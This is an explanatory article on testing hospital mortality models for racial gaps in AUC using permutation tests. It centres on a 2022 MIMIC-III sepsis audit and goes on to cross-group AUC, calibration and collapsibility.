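# Testing hospital mortality models for racial gaps in AUC with permutation tests

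## Mortality scores, racial groups and AUC

A hospital mortality model, or mortality classifier, scores each patient's risk of death, usually death before leaving hospital. Doctors and nurses use these scores to decide which patients to watch more closely and whose care to discuss. A model may work better for some patients than for others, so researchers audit these models by race. One measure they use is AUC, which describes how well the scores separate patients who die from patients who survive. They compute it for each racial group and compare it with the AUC for all patients. A group can fall below the overall figure by luck, particularly if it is small. To judge how much luck could explain, researchers can use a permutation test, which shuffles the group labels among the patients many times and counts how often the shuffled data show a gap as large as the real one. A 2022 audit of 16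 classifiers for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, compared five racial groups in this way.

### What the models take in and who uses the scores

*From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) describes CHARTwatch, a model that a Toronto hospital introduced on its general medicine ward in 2020. Every hour, the model uses age, sex, laboratory results and vital signs to place each patient in a high, medium or low risk group for death in hospital or transfer to intensive care. When a patient enters the high-risk group, the ward's physicians and charge nurse get an alert on their phones, and staff should then measure vital signs every four hours. The alert also prompts them to consider early whether the patient needs an intensive care bed. Charge nurses use a twice-daily list of risk groups to assign experienced nurses to high-risk patients, and a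 palliative care team contacts the physicians of patients who are newly at high risk. On a ward of about 84 patients, the system sent an average of 2.6 alerts a day.

Other models use a fixed window of data. The models in *Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset* (Meng, Trinh and colleagues, 2022) used 164 measurements and patient characteristics from the first 24 hours of an intensive care stay to estimate the probability of death in hospital. Their inputs included ethnicity, whereas CHARTwatch's only demographic inputs are age and sex. An audit by race can cover both kinds of model because it requires only each patient's score, outcome and recorded race.

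Some hospitals use the score to start conversations about goals of care, meaning what a seriously ill patient wants from treatment. Chi, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Advanced Care Planning for Hospitalized Patients Following Clinician Notification of Patient Mortality*, studied a community hospital in St Louis where a model scored patients on their second day. If the score exceeded 0.25 and the patient met the study's other criteria, a member of the research team messaged the physician. Physicians documented a goals-of-care discussion for 60% of these patients, compared with 16% of similar patients at neighbouring hospitals. Models also predict death over different periods. *Characterizing the Documentation of Time-Limited Trials in Goals of Care Notes* describes a 21-hospital system that uses a model to identify patients with more than a 30% risk of dying within 90 days.

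Developers fit a model to one set of patients, the training set, and judge it on another, the test set, because a model can pick up chance patterns in its training data that will not recur. Some divide patients more or less at random. *Pain Reassessment from Pulse Waveforms with Language Model Explanations* (2026) assigned each patient to the training set with probability 0.70, to the test set with probability 0.15, and otherwise to a validation set, which developers commonly use for tuning. Others divide by date. Pou-Prom and colleagues built CHARTwatch on admissions up to December 2019 and tested it on patients from the first five months of 2020. An audit normally counts only the test patients, so a group with few patients in the hospital's records has even fewer in the audit.

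Much of this research uses MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), a family of databases of anonymised records from one Boston hospital. MIMIC-III has more than 60,000 intensive care admissions from 2001 to 2012. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) presents a release that covers 2008 to 2019, so the two databases overlap by several years. In that release, the patient died in hospital in 11.6% of intensive care stays.

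### Race in the hospital record

*Assessing the accuracy of electronic health record gender identity and REaL data* (Proumen, Connolly and colleagues, 2023) reports that a registration clerk enters the patient's race in most American health care organisations. Proumen and colleagues asked 117 patients at a New York medical centre to state their own race, and the recorded race was different for 13%, including every patient who identified as multiracial. Clerks do not always ask patients their race, and *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data* (Tsalidis, Bharadwaj and Shen, 2025) cites research in which clerks judged it by surname or appearance. The 1997 federal standard, revised in 2024, had five categories for race and two for ethnicity. Hospitals could keep longer lists if each entry belonged to a federal category, and some sites in a project that Tsalidis and colleagues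 describe had lists of more than 100 entries.

Long lists of ethnicity categories leave many of them nearly empty. In the MIMIC-III cohort of *Pain Reassessment from Pulse Waveforms with Language Model Explanations*, the ethnicity field had 36 categories, and 28 of them had only 188 patients combined. A test set with 15% of those patients would have about 28 people, or one per category on average, which is too few to compute an AUC for each category.

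Auditors therefore merge or omit categories in different ways. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) reduced the MIMIC-III field to Black, White and "other", which combined Asian and Hispanic patients with people who had declined to answer. *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* kept Asian and Hispanic patients separate but excluded Native Americans because there were too few. In MIMIC-IV, staff record race at each admission, so one patient's entries can conflict. *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025) used each patient's most frequent entry. Because of these choices, a group with the same name can include different patients in two audits of the same database.

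### AUC as a count of pairs

AUC is short for "area under the curve". The curve in question, the receiver operating characteristic or ROC curve, plots the share of deaths that a model catches against the share of survivors it wrongly flags, at every possible cut-off (hence the other common abbreviation, AUROC). The area under it has a simpler meaning, which Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, set out. Take every pair that consists of one patient who died and one who survived. AUC is the share of those pairs in which the patient who died had the higher score:

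AUC = (correctly ordered pairs + half of any ties) ÷ (number of deaths × number of survivors)

A model that scores patients at random has an AUC of about 0.5, and one that gives every patient who died a higher score than every survivor has an AUC of 1. Six invented patients from two groups, A and B, are enough to calculate an AUC by hand.

| Patient | Group | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.80 | died |
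| 2 | B | 0.50 | survived |
| 3 | A | 0.40 | survived |
| 4 | B | 0.35 | died |
| 5 | B | 0.20 | survived |
| 6 | A | 0.10 | survived |

Two deaths and four survivors make eight pairs. Patient 1 scored higher than all four survivors, which gives four correct pairs. Patient 4 scored higher than patients 5 and 6 but lower than patients 2 and 3, which gives two more. The overall AUC is 6/8, or 0.75.

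Group B has one death (patient 4) and two survivors (patients 2 and 5), which form two pairs. The model ordered one of them correctly, so the within-group AUC is 0.5. The subgroup-minus-overall gap is the group's AUC minus the AUC for all patients, or 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25. In group A, the model ordered both pairs correctly, so the within-group AUC is 1.

The overall AUC is calculated from eight pairs, only four of which are within a group. The other four are cross-group pairs, which compare a death in one group with a survivor in the other, so they count towards the overall AUC but not towards either group's own. Three of these four are in the right order, giving a cross-group AUC of 0.75.

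On real patients, CHARTwatch had an AUC of 0.79 in its test data and 0.76 in its first 19 months of use. This means that a randomly chosen patient who died or went to intensive care had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did neither about three times in four.

### Calibration

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Calibration is whether the scores are correct as probabilities. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of patients with a predicted 20% risk of death will die.

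Suppose a model gives three patients risks of 3%, 2% and 1%, and the first one dies. The patient who died had a higher predicted risk than both survivors, so the AUC is 1. But the model predicted only 0.06 deaths in total, and there was one. Multiplying each risk by 30 gives 90%, 60% and 30%. The order is the same, so the AUC is still 1, but the model now predicts 1.8 deaths, nearly twice as many as occurred. Three patients are too few to judge calibration in practice, but the arithmetic is the same for three thousand.

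Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that ranked patients well but underestimated their risk. The model, ADNEX, estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Among 894 women it had an AUC of 0.91, but there were 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted. Adjusting the probabilities to fit the new data brought them closer to the observed rates. That kind of correction cannot improve AUC because it does not change the order of the patients.

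### Testing a gap by shuffling labels

Group B's AUC was 0.25 below the overall AUC, based on two pairs. A significance test measures how easily chance could produce such a gap. It starts from a null hypothesis, which states that there is no real difference. Here, that means roughly that the group labels are unrelated to the patients' scores or outcomes. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. It is often misread as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. By convention, researchers call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

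If the labels have nothing to do with scores or outcomes, any other way of handing out the same labels was just as likely as the one that occurred. A permutation test uses this fact directly. Each of the six patients keeps the same score and outcome, and the three B labels go to a new set of three patients. There are 20 ways to choose three patients from six. Four of them put only survivors in group B, which leaves no pairs to count, so this example sets them aside. The other 16, which include the real labelling, give these results:

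| AUC in group B | Gap from the overall 0.75 | Number of labellings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.75 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 6 |
| 1 | +0.25 | 9 |

The only AUC of 0 comes from grouping patient 4 with patients 2 and 3, the two survivors who scored higher. Seven of the 16 labellings give a gap of −0.25 or lower, so the p-value is 7/16, or 0.44, and a gap like group B's is not unusual.

That test was one-sided because it counted only gaps where group B had the lower AUC. A two-sided test counts gaps in either direction that are at least as large as the observed one. In this example, every labelling gives a gap of 0.25 or more in one direction or the other, so the two-sided p-value is 1. Researchers should choose between the two tests before they see the data, because the choice can determine whether a result is significant.

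With hundreds or thousands of patients, there are too many possible labellings to list, so a computer draws a large number at random, say 10,000. If 200 of them produce a gap at least as extreme as the real one, the p-value is about 0.02.

The size of the gap that chance can produce depends mainly on the number of patients and, for AUC, especially on the number of deaths when deaths are few. The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary if the study were repeated on new patients from the same population. For ADNEX, Van Calster and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.89 to 0.93 around the AUC of 0.91. Such an interval usually extends about two standard errors to each side, so the standard error is about 0.01. With a quarter as many women, it would be about 0.02.

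The goals-of-care study illustrates how group size affects p-values. When Chi and colleagues split their results by race, physicians who had received a message documented a discussion for 70% of Black patients, against 33% in the comparison group. For White patients, the figures were 57% and 14%. The differences are similar, at 37 and 43 percentage points, but the p-value was 0.03 for Black patients and below 0.001 for White patients. The comparison included 41 Black patients and 289 White patients.

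Power is the probability that a test will give a significant result when a real difference of a stated size exists. Researchers often plan studies to have 80% power. The six-patient example has no power at the 0.05 level, because even if group B's AUC had been 0, the worst possible, the p-value would have been 1/16, or 0.06. A non-significant result from such a small group is therefore no evidence that the model ranks that group's patients well. Van Calster and colleagues make the same complaint about significance tests of calibration, saying that researchers with small studies wrongly take a non-significant result as proof of good calibration. They add that in a very large study a significant result may reflect an error too small to matter.

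## The case for testing AUC gaps: the 2022 sepsis audit

A hospital that checks a mortality classifier only on all its patients together can miss a group in which the classifier barely works. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), who tried out their audit procedure *KAISEN* on synthetic patients, argue that overall AUC can stay high while ranking, calibration or the rate of missed cases differs sharply between groups. When a mortality score misses a case, they expect the deteriorating patient to stay at a lower level of care until it may be too late to help. A false alarm can lead to a premature conversation about goals of care.

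Overall AUC can hide a model's errors within a small group. It measures how often the model orders a pair of patients correctly, where one died and one survived, and few of those pairs come from within a small group. The sepsis audit had 1,735 test patients, of whom about 251 died, which makes roughly 372,000 pairs. Fifty of the patients were Asian. If seven of them died, which would match the death rate among Asian patients in the full data, the group had 7 × 43 = 301 pairs of its own, or 0.08% of the total. If the model ordered all 301 wrongly instead of correctly, the overall AUC would fall by less than 0.001.

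### Why test a gap instead of only reporting it

Computing a separate AUC for each group reveals such failures, but it also produces gaps where there is no failure. In *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*, DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020) object that under common fairness metrics, any nonzero value counts as unfair, although two groups will differ by chance alone. In the sepsis audit, for example, none of the 80 racial gaps (five groups, 16 classifiers) is exactly zero, and the smallest, 0.0003, is too small to call a disparity.

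*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that several common summary measures of how much performance varies between groups, including the largest difference between any two of them, overestimate that variation on average. If five groups have the same true AUC, their estimated AUCs will still differ, and the difference between the highest and lowest will tend to be larger when the groups are small. An auditor who reports only that difference will therefore find a disparity in every model, including those with no true gap.

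One way to deal with chance gaps is to ignore those below a fixed size. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, a 2026 study of mortality prediction in MIMIC-IV, flagged groups whose AUC was more than 0.03 below the overall figure. One was the 1,840 patients aged 80 or older, whose AUC was 0.853 against 0.897 overall. A fixed cut-off is reasonable for a group that large, but it works badly for small groups because, unlike a significance test, it doesn't take group size into account. A rough calculation suggests that, in a test set like the sepsis audit's, the AUC for a random 50 patients would fall more than 0.03 below the overall AUC by chance about 40% of the time. For a random 1,289 patients, the size of the audit's White group, this would happen about 0.2% of the time.

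DiCiccio and colleagues favour permutation tests because they work with any metric the auditor can calculate. A formula-based test, such as DeLong's method for AUC, requires someone to have worked out the metric's standard error first. Sutariya and Petersen (2025) built permutation tests into *meval*, a toolbox for medical imaging that covers metrics from sensitivity to calibration error. When they tried it on a model that classifies skin lesions, accuracy differed significantly between groups of patients but AUC did not. They attribute the differences in accuracy mainly to different rates of malignancy. An auditor who had tested only accuracy could easily have concluded that the model was worse at separating malignant from benign lesions in some groups. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) extends permutation testing of clinical risk models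 to calibration, true-positive rate and precision.

DiCiccio and colleagues support permutation tests on the condition that each gap is divided by its standard error before it is compared with the gaps from shuffled data. Without this step, the test can give misleading p-values when the groups differ in ways other than the metric.

### How the audit worked

In *Comparison between machine learning methods for mortality prediction for sepsis patients* (2022), Wang, Li and colleagues applied permutation tests to data from patients in MIMIC-III. They had released the same results in a 2021 preprint, *Disparities in Social Determinants among Performances of Mortality Prediction with Machine Learning*. They selected the first admissions of 11,791 patients from 23,620 intensive care admissions. They excluded children, patients with missing data, patients admitted for heart or chest surgery, and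 patients whose suspected infection began more than 24 hours before or after admission to intensive care.

The first half of the study compares six definitions of sepsis used by hospitals and researchers. To predict mortality, Wang and colleagues used the newest, Sepsis-3, which requires an infection with life-threatening organ dysfunction. Of the 5,783 patients who met this definition, 836 (14.5%) died in hospital.

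The classifiers' only inputs were age and two clinical scores from the first 24 hours. SOFA (sequential organ failure assessment) rates how badly the patient's organs are failing, and SIRS (systemic inflammatory response syndrome) counts signs of inflammation such as fever and a fast heart rate. Race was not an input, so any racial gap had to come from how these three inputs relate to death in each group, or from chance.

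The audit then went as follows:

1. Split the 5,783 patients at random in a ratio of 7:3, which gave 4,048 for training and 1,735 for testing.
2. Train each of the 16 classifiers on the whole training set. To choose a classifier's settings, hold back one fifth of the training patients at a time and check how well it does on them.
3. Calculate each classifier's AUC for all 1,735 test patients.
4. Take one classifier and one racial group, and calculate the subgroup-minus-overall gap.
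5. Run 1,000 permutations to get a one-tailed (one-sided) p-value for that gap.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for every group and every classifier, which makes 80 tests.
7. Compare the groups with each other, two at a time, again with 1,000 permutations but with two-tailed tests. Ten pairs of groups and 16 classifiers make 160 more tests.

Wang and colleagues did the same for sex, marital status, insurance and language. They found few or no significant gaps for the first three.

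Step 4 compares each group with a test set that includes the group itself. This makes little difference for the 50 Asian patients. But 74% of the test patients were White, so they largely determined the overall AUC, and their gap could hardly be large. Auditors often avoid this by comparing each group with everyone outside it, as Sutariya and Petersen do. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) does the same, using DeLong's method to compare the AUCs. Some studies still compare each group with the whole, including *Development and validation of a digital biomarker for peripheral artery disease*.

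### What it found

On the whole test set, ten of the 16 classifiers had AUCs between 0.774 and 0.779, and the other six ranged from 0.57 to 0.76. The table gives the gaps that Wang and colleagues published for four classifiers, with p-values in brackets. Logistic regression adds up weighted inputs to estimate a probability. A support vector machine fits a boundary between patients who died and patients who survived, and in the polynomial version this boundary can be curved. K-nearest neighbours bases its prediction on the most similar patients in the training set, and a random forest averages many decision trees.

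| Group | Test patients | Logistic regression | Polynomial support vector machine | K-nearest neighbours | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 50 | −0.2875 (0.010) | −0.2978 (0.006) | −0.1314 (0.141) | −0.0834 (0.207) |
| Black | 153 | −0.0257 (0.377) | +0.0027 (0.483) | −0.0628 (0.219) | −0.0939 (0.046) |
| Hispanic | 56 | −0.2061 (0.054) | −0.2751 (0.017) | −0.1865 (0.069) | −0.1226 (0.112) |
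| Other | 187 | +0.0043 (0.495) | +0.0087 (0.431) | −0.0144 (0.372) | +0.0536 (0.120) |
| White | 1,289 | +0.0174 (0.273) | +0.0154 (0.287) | +0.0214 (0.245) | +0.0056 (0.429) |
| Overall AUC | 1,735 | 0.7761 | 0.7751 | 0.7299 | 0.6459 |

Adding each gap to the overall AUC gives the AUC within that group. For logistic regression, the overall AUC is 0.78, and the group AUCs are 0.79 among White patients, 0.57 among Hispanic patients and 0.49 among Asian patients. If the last figure is right, the model did no better than chance at separating Asian patients who died from those who survived. Supporters of group audits want to detect failures like this, which can't be seen from the overall AUC alone.

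The AUC gap was significant for Asian patients with 13 of the 16 classifiers, for Hispanic patients with nine, and for Black patients with only the random forest. No classifier had a significant gap for White patients or for the "other" group, which combined American Indian, Pacific Islander and multiracial patients with those of unspecified race. All 16 classifiers had a lower AUC among Asian patients than overall, and 15 had a lower AUC among Hispanic patients. Classifiers that share their inputs and test patients tend to make the same errors, so 13 significant results are much weaker evidence than 13 separate studies would be.

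In the random forest results, the Black gap (−0.09) was significant, but the larger Hispanic gap (−0.12) was not. There were nearly three times as many Black patients, and chance gaps are smaller in a larger group. Unlike a comparison of the raw gaps, a test accounts for this difference in group size.

Wang and colleagues found an even larger gap by language. Among 39 Spanish-speaking patients, 13 of the 16 classifiers had an AUC significantly below their overall AUC, and the AUC for logistic regression was 0.32 lower.

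Pairwise comparisons support the result for Asian patients more strongly than the result for Hispanic patients. AUC differed significantly between Asian and White patients for 13 classifiers, between Asian patients and the "other" group for 12, between Asian and Black patients for seven, and between Hispanic and White patients for only three.

Part of the reason is that the pairwise tests were two-tailed, while the comparisons with the whole test set used one-tailed tests whose direction evidently depended on the data. White patients had higher AUCs than the whole test set with all 16 classifiers, and a test for a decrease would have given p-values above 0.5. The published values run from 0.245 to 0.490, so Wang and colleagues must have tested for an increase when the gap was positive and for a decrease when it was negative. Choosing the direction this way gives a false positive about 10%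 of the time at the 0.05 level, because a large enough gap in either direction counts as significant. Doubling the p-values roughly corrects for this. After doubling, all 13 significant results for Asian patients remain significant (one of them at exactly 0.05), but only two of the nine for Hispanic patients do, and the one for Black patients does not.

The count of nine is also uncertain. DiCiccio and colleagues point out that a p-value from random shuffles is an estimate, which becomes more precise with more shuffles. With 1,000 shuffles, a p-value near 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.007. The Hispanic gap had a p-value of 0.054 with logistic regression and 0.045 with one of the linear support vector machines, so a new set of shuffles could easily have moved either one across the 0.05 threshold.

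### What the permutations shuffled

Wang and colleagues write that they ran permutation tests 1,000 times to compare the AUCs of the entire cohort and the subpopulations, but they do not say what they permuted. Other papers are more explicit. *Modeling Short-Term Symptom Changes and Behavioral Subtypes of Depression and Anxiety*, for example, reports shuffling the group labels, keeping the group sizes fixed, and counting the shuffled differences that exceeded the observed one in either direction.

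There are two plausible ways to run such a test when one of the two samples contains the other:

- **Random subsets.** To test the Hispanic gap, draw 56 of the 1,735 test patients at random, calculate their AUC and subtract the overall AUC. This amounts to shuffling the race labels, as in the six-patient example.
- **Pooling.** Treat the 56 Hispanic patients and the full test set as two separate samples. Put them together to make 1,791 records, in which every Hispanic patient appears twice. Shuffle these records, deal them out again into sets of 56 and 1,735, and compare the AUCs of the two sets.

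Neither the article nor its supplement settles the matter. Wang and colleagues describe the supplement as additional tables, and they name the software libraries they used but provide no code.

The published p-values do contain a clue, because the two procedures give very different answers for a large group. Let N be the number of test patients, n the number in the group and s the standard error of the overall AUC. If the group does not differ from the rest, the shuffled gaps have a standard deviation of about:

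- s × √(N/n − 1) with random subsets
- s × √(N/n + 1) with pooling

The spread from random subsets shrinks towards zero as the group grows, because a subset containing almost every test patient must have almost the same AUC as the full test set. Pooling keeps the spread at or above s × √2, because the two sets vary separately.

For logistic regression, a standard approximation gives s ≈ 0.018. English speakers made up 1,536 of the 1,735 test patients, and their AUC was 0.0145 above the overall AUC. With random subsets, the shuffled gaps would have a standard deviation of about 0.006, which makes the observed gap fairly unusual. With pooling, the standard deviation would be about 0.026, and the observed gap would be ordinary. The next table compares the p-values each procedure should give with those Wang and colleagues published.

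| Group and classifier | Gap | Expected p, random subsets | Expected p, pooling | Published p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English speakers, logistic regression | +0.0145 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.293 |
| White patients, logistic regression | +0.0174 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.273 |
| White patients, k-nearest neighbours | +0.0214 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.245 |

The published values are close to what pooling would give and far from what random subsets would give. The inference that pooling was used relies on rounded results and an approximate formula, and only the original code could confirm it.

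*Assessing Social Determinants-Related Performance Bias of Machine Learning Models* (Liu and Luo, 2021) suggests a third possibility. It audited four classifiers that predict hyperchloremia, an excess of chloride in the blood. Luo also co-wrote the sepsis audit, and both studies used MIMIC-III. Liu and Luo resampled the patients in each group 1,000 times, calculated an AUC each time, and then seem to have run the permutation test on these lists of AUCs instead of on patients. The p-value then depends on the number of resamples, which the researcher can make as large as they like. They found significant gaps in 40 of 44 comparisons, and one gap of only 0.002 had a p-value below 0.001. If the sepsis audit had used the same method, the White gap of 0.0174 would almost certainly have been significant too.

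The choice between pooling and random subsets hardly affects the main findings. For groups of 50 or 56 patients, the two methods give standard deviations that differ by about 3%. The choice matters more for White patients, whose AUC gap with logistic regression would have been borderline significant with random subsets. The lack of any significant result for them is therefore partly due to pooling.

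### What Wang and colleagues concluded

Wang and colleagues concluded that a model trained on all patients can perform worse in some groups, naming Asian, Hispanic and Spanish-speaking patients. They wrote that some groups may benefit less than others from a classifier even when its overall performance is decent. They hoped the evidence would help doctors working on fairer diagnosis and researchers who develop the models.

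The 2022 audit also called for a more "versatile" diagnostic system for sepsis. Its AUC results give little direct support for that, because they concern the ranking of patients whom Sepsis-3 had already identified as having sepsis. The recommendation fits better with the first half of the study, which found that the six definitions identified different proportions of patients in different groups.

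The audit also did not test whether training a separate model for each group would help. Liu and Luo tried this for hyperchloremia, training 40 models on single groups, defined by race, sex or insurance, and comparing them with models trained on everyone. Eight did better, by small margins, and 32 did worse. A model for one group has fewer patients to learn from, and for some groups in their data it had far fewer. The models for Asian patients had 480 training patients, compared with 23,330 for the general models.

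In their discussion, Wang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they excluded every patient with missing values. They planned to fill in these values in later work and to study whether missing data are related to patients' social circumstances. If staff record some measurements less often for one group, the patients who remain in the analysis may not be typical of that group. They also planned to consider interactions between the inputs, such as a SOFA score that indicates a different risk of death at age 40 than at age 80. They do not discuss the small number of deaths in the Asian and Hispanic groups, the number of tests they ran, or their reliance on a single random split of the patients.

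## The case against comparing AUC within each group

Hospitals usually rank all their patients together. CHARTwatch sorts everyone on the ward into the same three risk groups, and the St Louis hospital used a single cut-off of 0.25. A within-group AUC leaves out comparisons between patients of different racial groups, and it stays the same whether the predicted risks are too high, too low or correct. Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, argue that within-group AUC "may be a woefully incomplete measure of fairness" where hospitals apply the same decision rules to everyone.

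### What goes into the overall AUC

The objection starts from an identity that Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, set out. Let AUC(a, b) be the chance that a random patient from group a who died had a higher score than a random survivor from group b. Then:

overall AUC = sum, over every choice of a and b, of (a's share of all deaths) × (b's share of all survivors) × AUC(a, b)

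When a and b are the same group, AUC(a, b) is the within-group AUC. When they differ, it is a cross-group AUC, which Kallus and Zhou call xAUC. The product of the two shares is the proportion of all death-survivor pairs that AUC(a, b) covers, so the overall AUC is a weighted average of all the within-group and cross-group AUCs.

Suppose that in group A every patient who dies has a score of 0.6 and every survivor has 0.4. In group B, patients who die have 0.3 and survivors have 0.1. The groups have the same size and death rate, so if we pair every patient who died with every survivor, each of the four combinations of groups makes up a quarter of the pairs.

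| Patient who died | Survivor | Scores | Share of pairs | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.6 and 0.4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| B | B | 0.3 and 0.1 | 1/4 | 1 |
| A | B | 0.6 and 0.1 | 1/4 | 1 |
| B | A | 0.3 and 0.4 | 1/4 | 0 |

The overall AUC is 0.75 and both within-group AUCs are 1. An audit that subtracts the overall AUC from each group's AUC would give both groups +0.25, so both would look better than average. Yet the model ranks every patient who died in B below every survivor in A. With a cut-off of 0.35, staff would get an alert for every patient in A, including the survivors, and for nobody in B.

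Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, prove that the same thing can happen with any number of groups. Their score orders patients perfectly within each group, but orders patients from different groups almost entirely by group. With five equal groups, its overall AUC is only 0.6. This matters to a hospital choosing between two models, because a model that orders 80% of every kind of pair correctly would have a lower AUC than the model in the table within both groups, but an overall AUC 0.05 higher.

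Such reversals occur in real data, though not always. Movahhedrad and colleagues compared 35 methods of scoring a language model's uncertainty on four tasks. In 66 of the 595 pairs of methods, one method had the higher AUC on each task but the lower AUC for some mixture of the tasks. They also compared scores for an image classifier across four families of image corruption. In 15 comparisons, one score had the higher AUC on every family, and in all 15 it also had the higher AUC for every mixture.

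In the sepsis audit, roughly 20,900 death-survivor pairs included an Asian patient, but both patients were Asian in only an estimated 301 of them (1.4%).

The audit's published figures allow a rough estimate of how well the classifiers ranked pairs of patients from different groups. If all five groups had the same death rate, about 57% of the pairs were within a group. For logistic regression to reach its overall AUC of 0.776, the other 43% must have had an average AUC of about 0.76, compared with 0.79 among White patients. So there was no general failure like the one in the invented example. But most cross-group pairs matched a White patient with someone from the Black or "other" group, and the average could easily hide a poor result for 50 Asian patients.

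### Cross-group and group-level AUC

Two groups, A and B, have two cross-group AUCs. One compares patients who died in group A with survivors in group B, and the other compares patients who died in group B with survivors in group A. In the invented example, the first is 1 and the second is 0, which shows that the model ranks deaths in group B too low.

Kallus and Zhou found a milder version in data on 4,658 people from the Framingham heart study. Their model predicted coronary heart disease within ten years, and its within-group AUC was 0.768 for both sexes. However, a man who developed the disease scored higher than a woman who did not 79.5% of the time, while a woman who developed it scored higher than a man who did not only 73.7% of the time. In criminal-justice data, the two measures gave opposite results. The within-group AUC was higher for Black defendants than for White defendants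 (0.737 against 0.701), but the model was much worse at telling Black defendants who did not reoffend from White defendants who committed a violent offence (0.604) than at telling White defendants who did not reoffend from Black defendants who committed a violent offence (0.813).

However, two cross-group AUCs can differ even when all of a model's risk estimates are correct. Suppose patients in group A have true risks of 40% or 20%, patients in group B have true risks of 10% or 5%, and the model estimates each patient's risk exactly. Every patient in B who dies ranks below every survivor in A, because the patients in B were at lower risk. Kallus and Zhou acknowledge that when outcome rates differ between groups, calling the disparity unfair requires the further assumption that random patients from each group should face similar risks of misranking. An auditor could remove the disparity by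 rescaling the scores so that both groups have the same distribution, but Movahhedrad and colleagues warn that this can discard useful information about risk.

The number of cross-group AUCs also grows quickly with the number of groups. Five groups have 20, plus five within-group AUCs. Wang, Hong and colleagues propose one number per group, the group-level AUC. It is the share of pairs ordered correctly among all death-survivor pairs with at least one member of the group. For Asian patients in the sepsis audit, it would use all 20,900 pairs, although about half would rely on the group's estimated seven deaths. Wang, Hong and colleagues caution that the measure is very uncertain for small groups.

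They tried it on PREVENT, an equation that estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease caused by narrowed arteries. PREVENT is not a mortality model, so the results illustrate how the measures behave but are not evidence about hospital mortality scores. The test set had 166,088 people, of whom 2,934 developed the disease. The table also includes the concordance index, a measure related to AUC that accounts for when each event happened.

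| Measure | Black | White | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-group AUC | 0.772 | 0.773 | 0.785 |
| Group-level AUC | 0.790 | 0.789 | 0.710 |
| Within-group concordance index | 0.777 | 0.776 | 0.769 |
| Group-level concordance index | 0.765 | 0.767 | 0.840 |

PREVENT's within-group AUC was slightly higher for Asian patients than for the other groups, but its group-level AUC, measured on pairs that included an Asian patient, was clearly lower. Wang, Hong and colleagues take this as evidence that within-group AUC can hide meaningful differences.

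The concordance index makes that reading less secure, because Asian patients have the highest group-level value instead of the lowest. Such a large reversal is surprising, since fewer than 2% of the patients had an event and so nearly every pair that counts towards the concordance index also counts towards AUC. Wang, Hong and colleagues say only that the two patterns are related but not identical. Until someone explains the reversal, the figure of 0.710 is weak evidence that PREVENT works badly for Asian patients.

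Another limitation of the group-level AUC is that it can detect a problem between the groups but cannot identify the group whose deaths the model ranks too low. In the invented example, three of the four kinds of pair involve group A, and the model orders two of those three correctly, so the group-level AUC for group A is 0.67. It is also 0.67 for group B.

### Collapsibility

Two groups can both beat the overall AUC because AUC is not collapsible. A measure is collapsible if its value in the whole population is a weighted average of its values in the subgroups. Statisticians know the problem best from measures of treatment effect. In an example from *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023), a drug has an odds ratio of 0.166 in men and 0.167 in women, but 0.26 in men and women together. (An odds ratio divides the odds of an outcome with treatment by the odds without it.)

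*Collapsibility of Performance Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI* (2026), by Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, applies the idea to prediction models. Movahhedrad and colleagues cite it among recent work on the non-collapsibility of AUC. Some common measures are collapsible, including sensitivity, the share of deaths that a model flags. Overall sensitivity is the average of the groups' sensitivities, weighted by their numbers of deaths. AUC can't be averaged this way because it also depends on pairs of patients from different groups, which no within-group AUC includes.

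The overall AUC is therefore an unreliable benchmark for an auditor. Every group's AUC can be above it, as in the invented example, or every group's can be below it. This can't happen with sensitivity, because if one group's sensitivity is below the overall figure, another's must be above it. Suppose a model uses only the patient's group to predict risk, and gives everyone in group A a risk of 30% and everyone in group B a risk of 10%, which are the true death rates. If the groups are equal in size, the overall AUC is 0.66. Within each group, all the scores are tied, so the AUC is 0.5, which is 0.16 below the overall figure.

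The benchmark also changes with the mix of patients. If group A in the first example made up 90% of the hospital's patients instead of half, the overall AUC would rise from 0.75 to 0.91. Both groups' gaps would shrink from +0.25 to +0.09, even though no patient's score had changed. *Reframing Population-Adjusted Indirect Comparisons as a Transportability Problem* (2026) similarly notes that non-collapsible measures of treatment effect are harder to transfer from one study population to another.

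This distortion seems to have been small in the sepsis audit. For logistic regression, the average of the five within-group AUCs, weighted by number of patients, is 0.772, close to the overall 0.776. The audit's pairwise tests avoid the distortion altogether because they compare one within-group AUC with another. The other objection still applies to them, since neither AUC depends on whether the predicted risks are accurate.

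### Calibration

If a hospital halved every score in group B, the AUC within that group would not change. But a patient with a true risk of 40% would get a score of 20%, and in the St Louis hospital the physician would get no message. Defenders of calibration argue that an audit should look for this kind of error because doctors act on the predicted risk itself.

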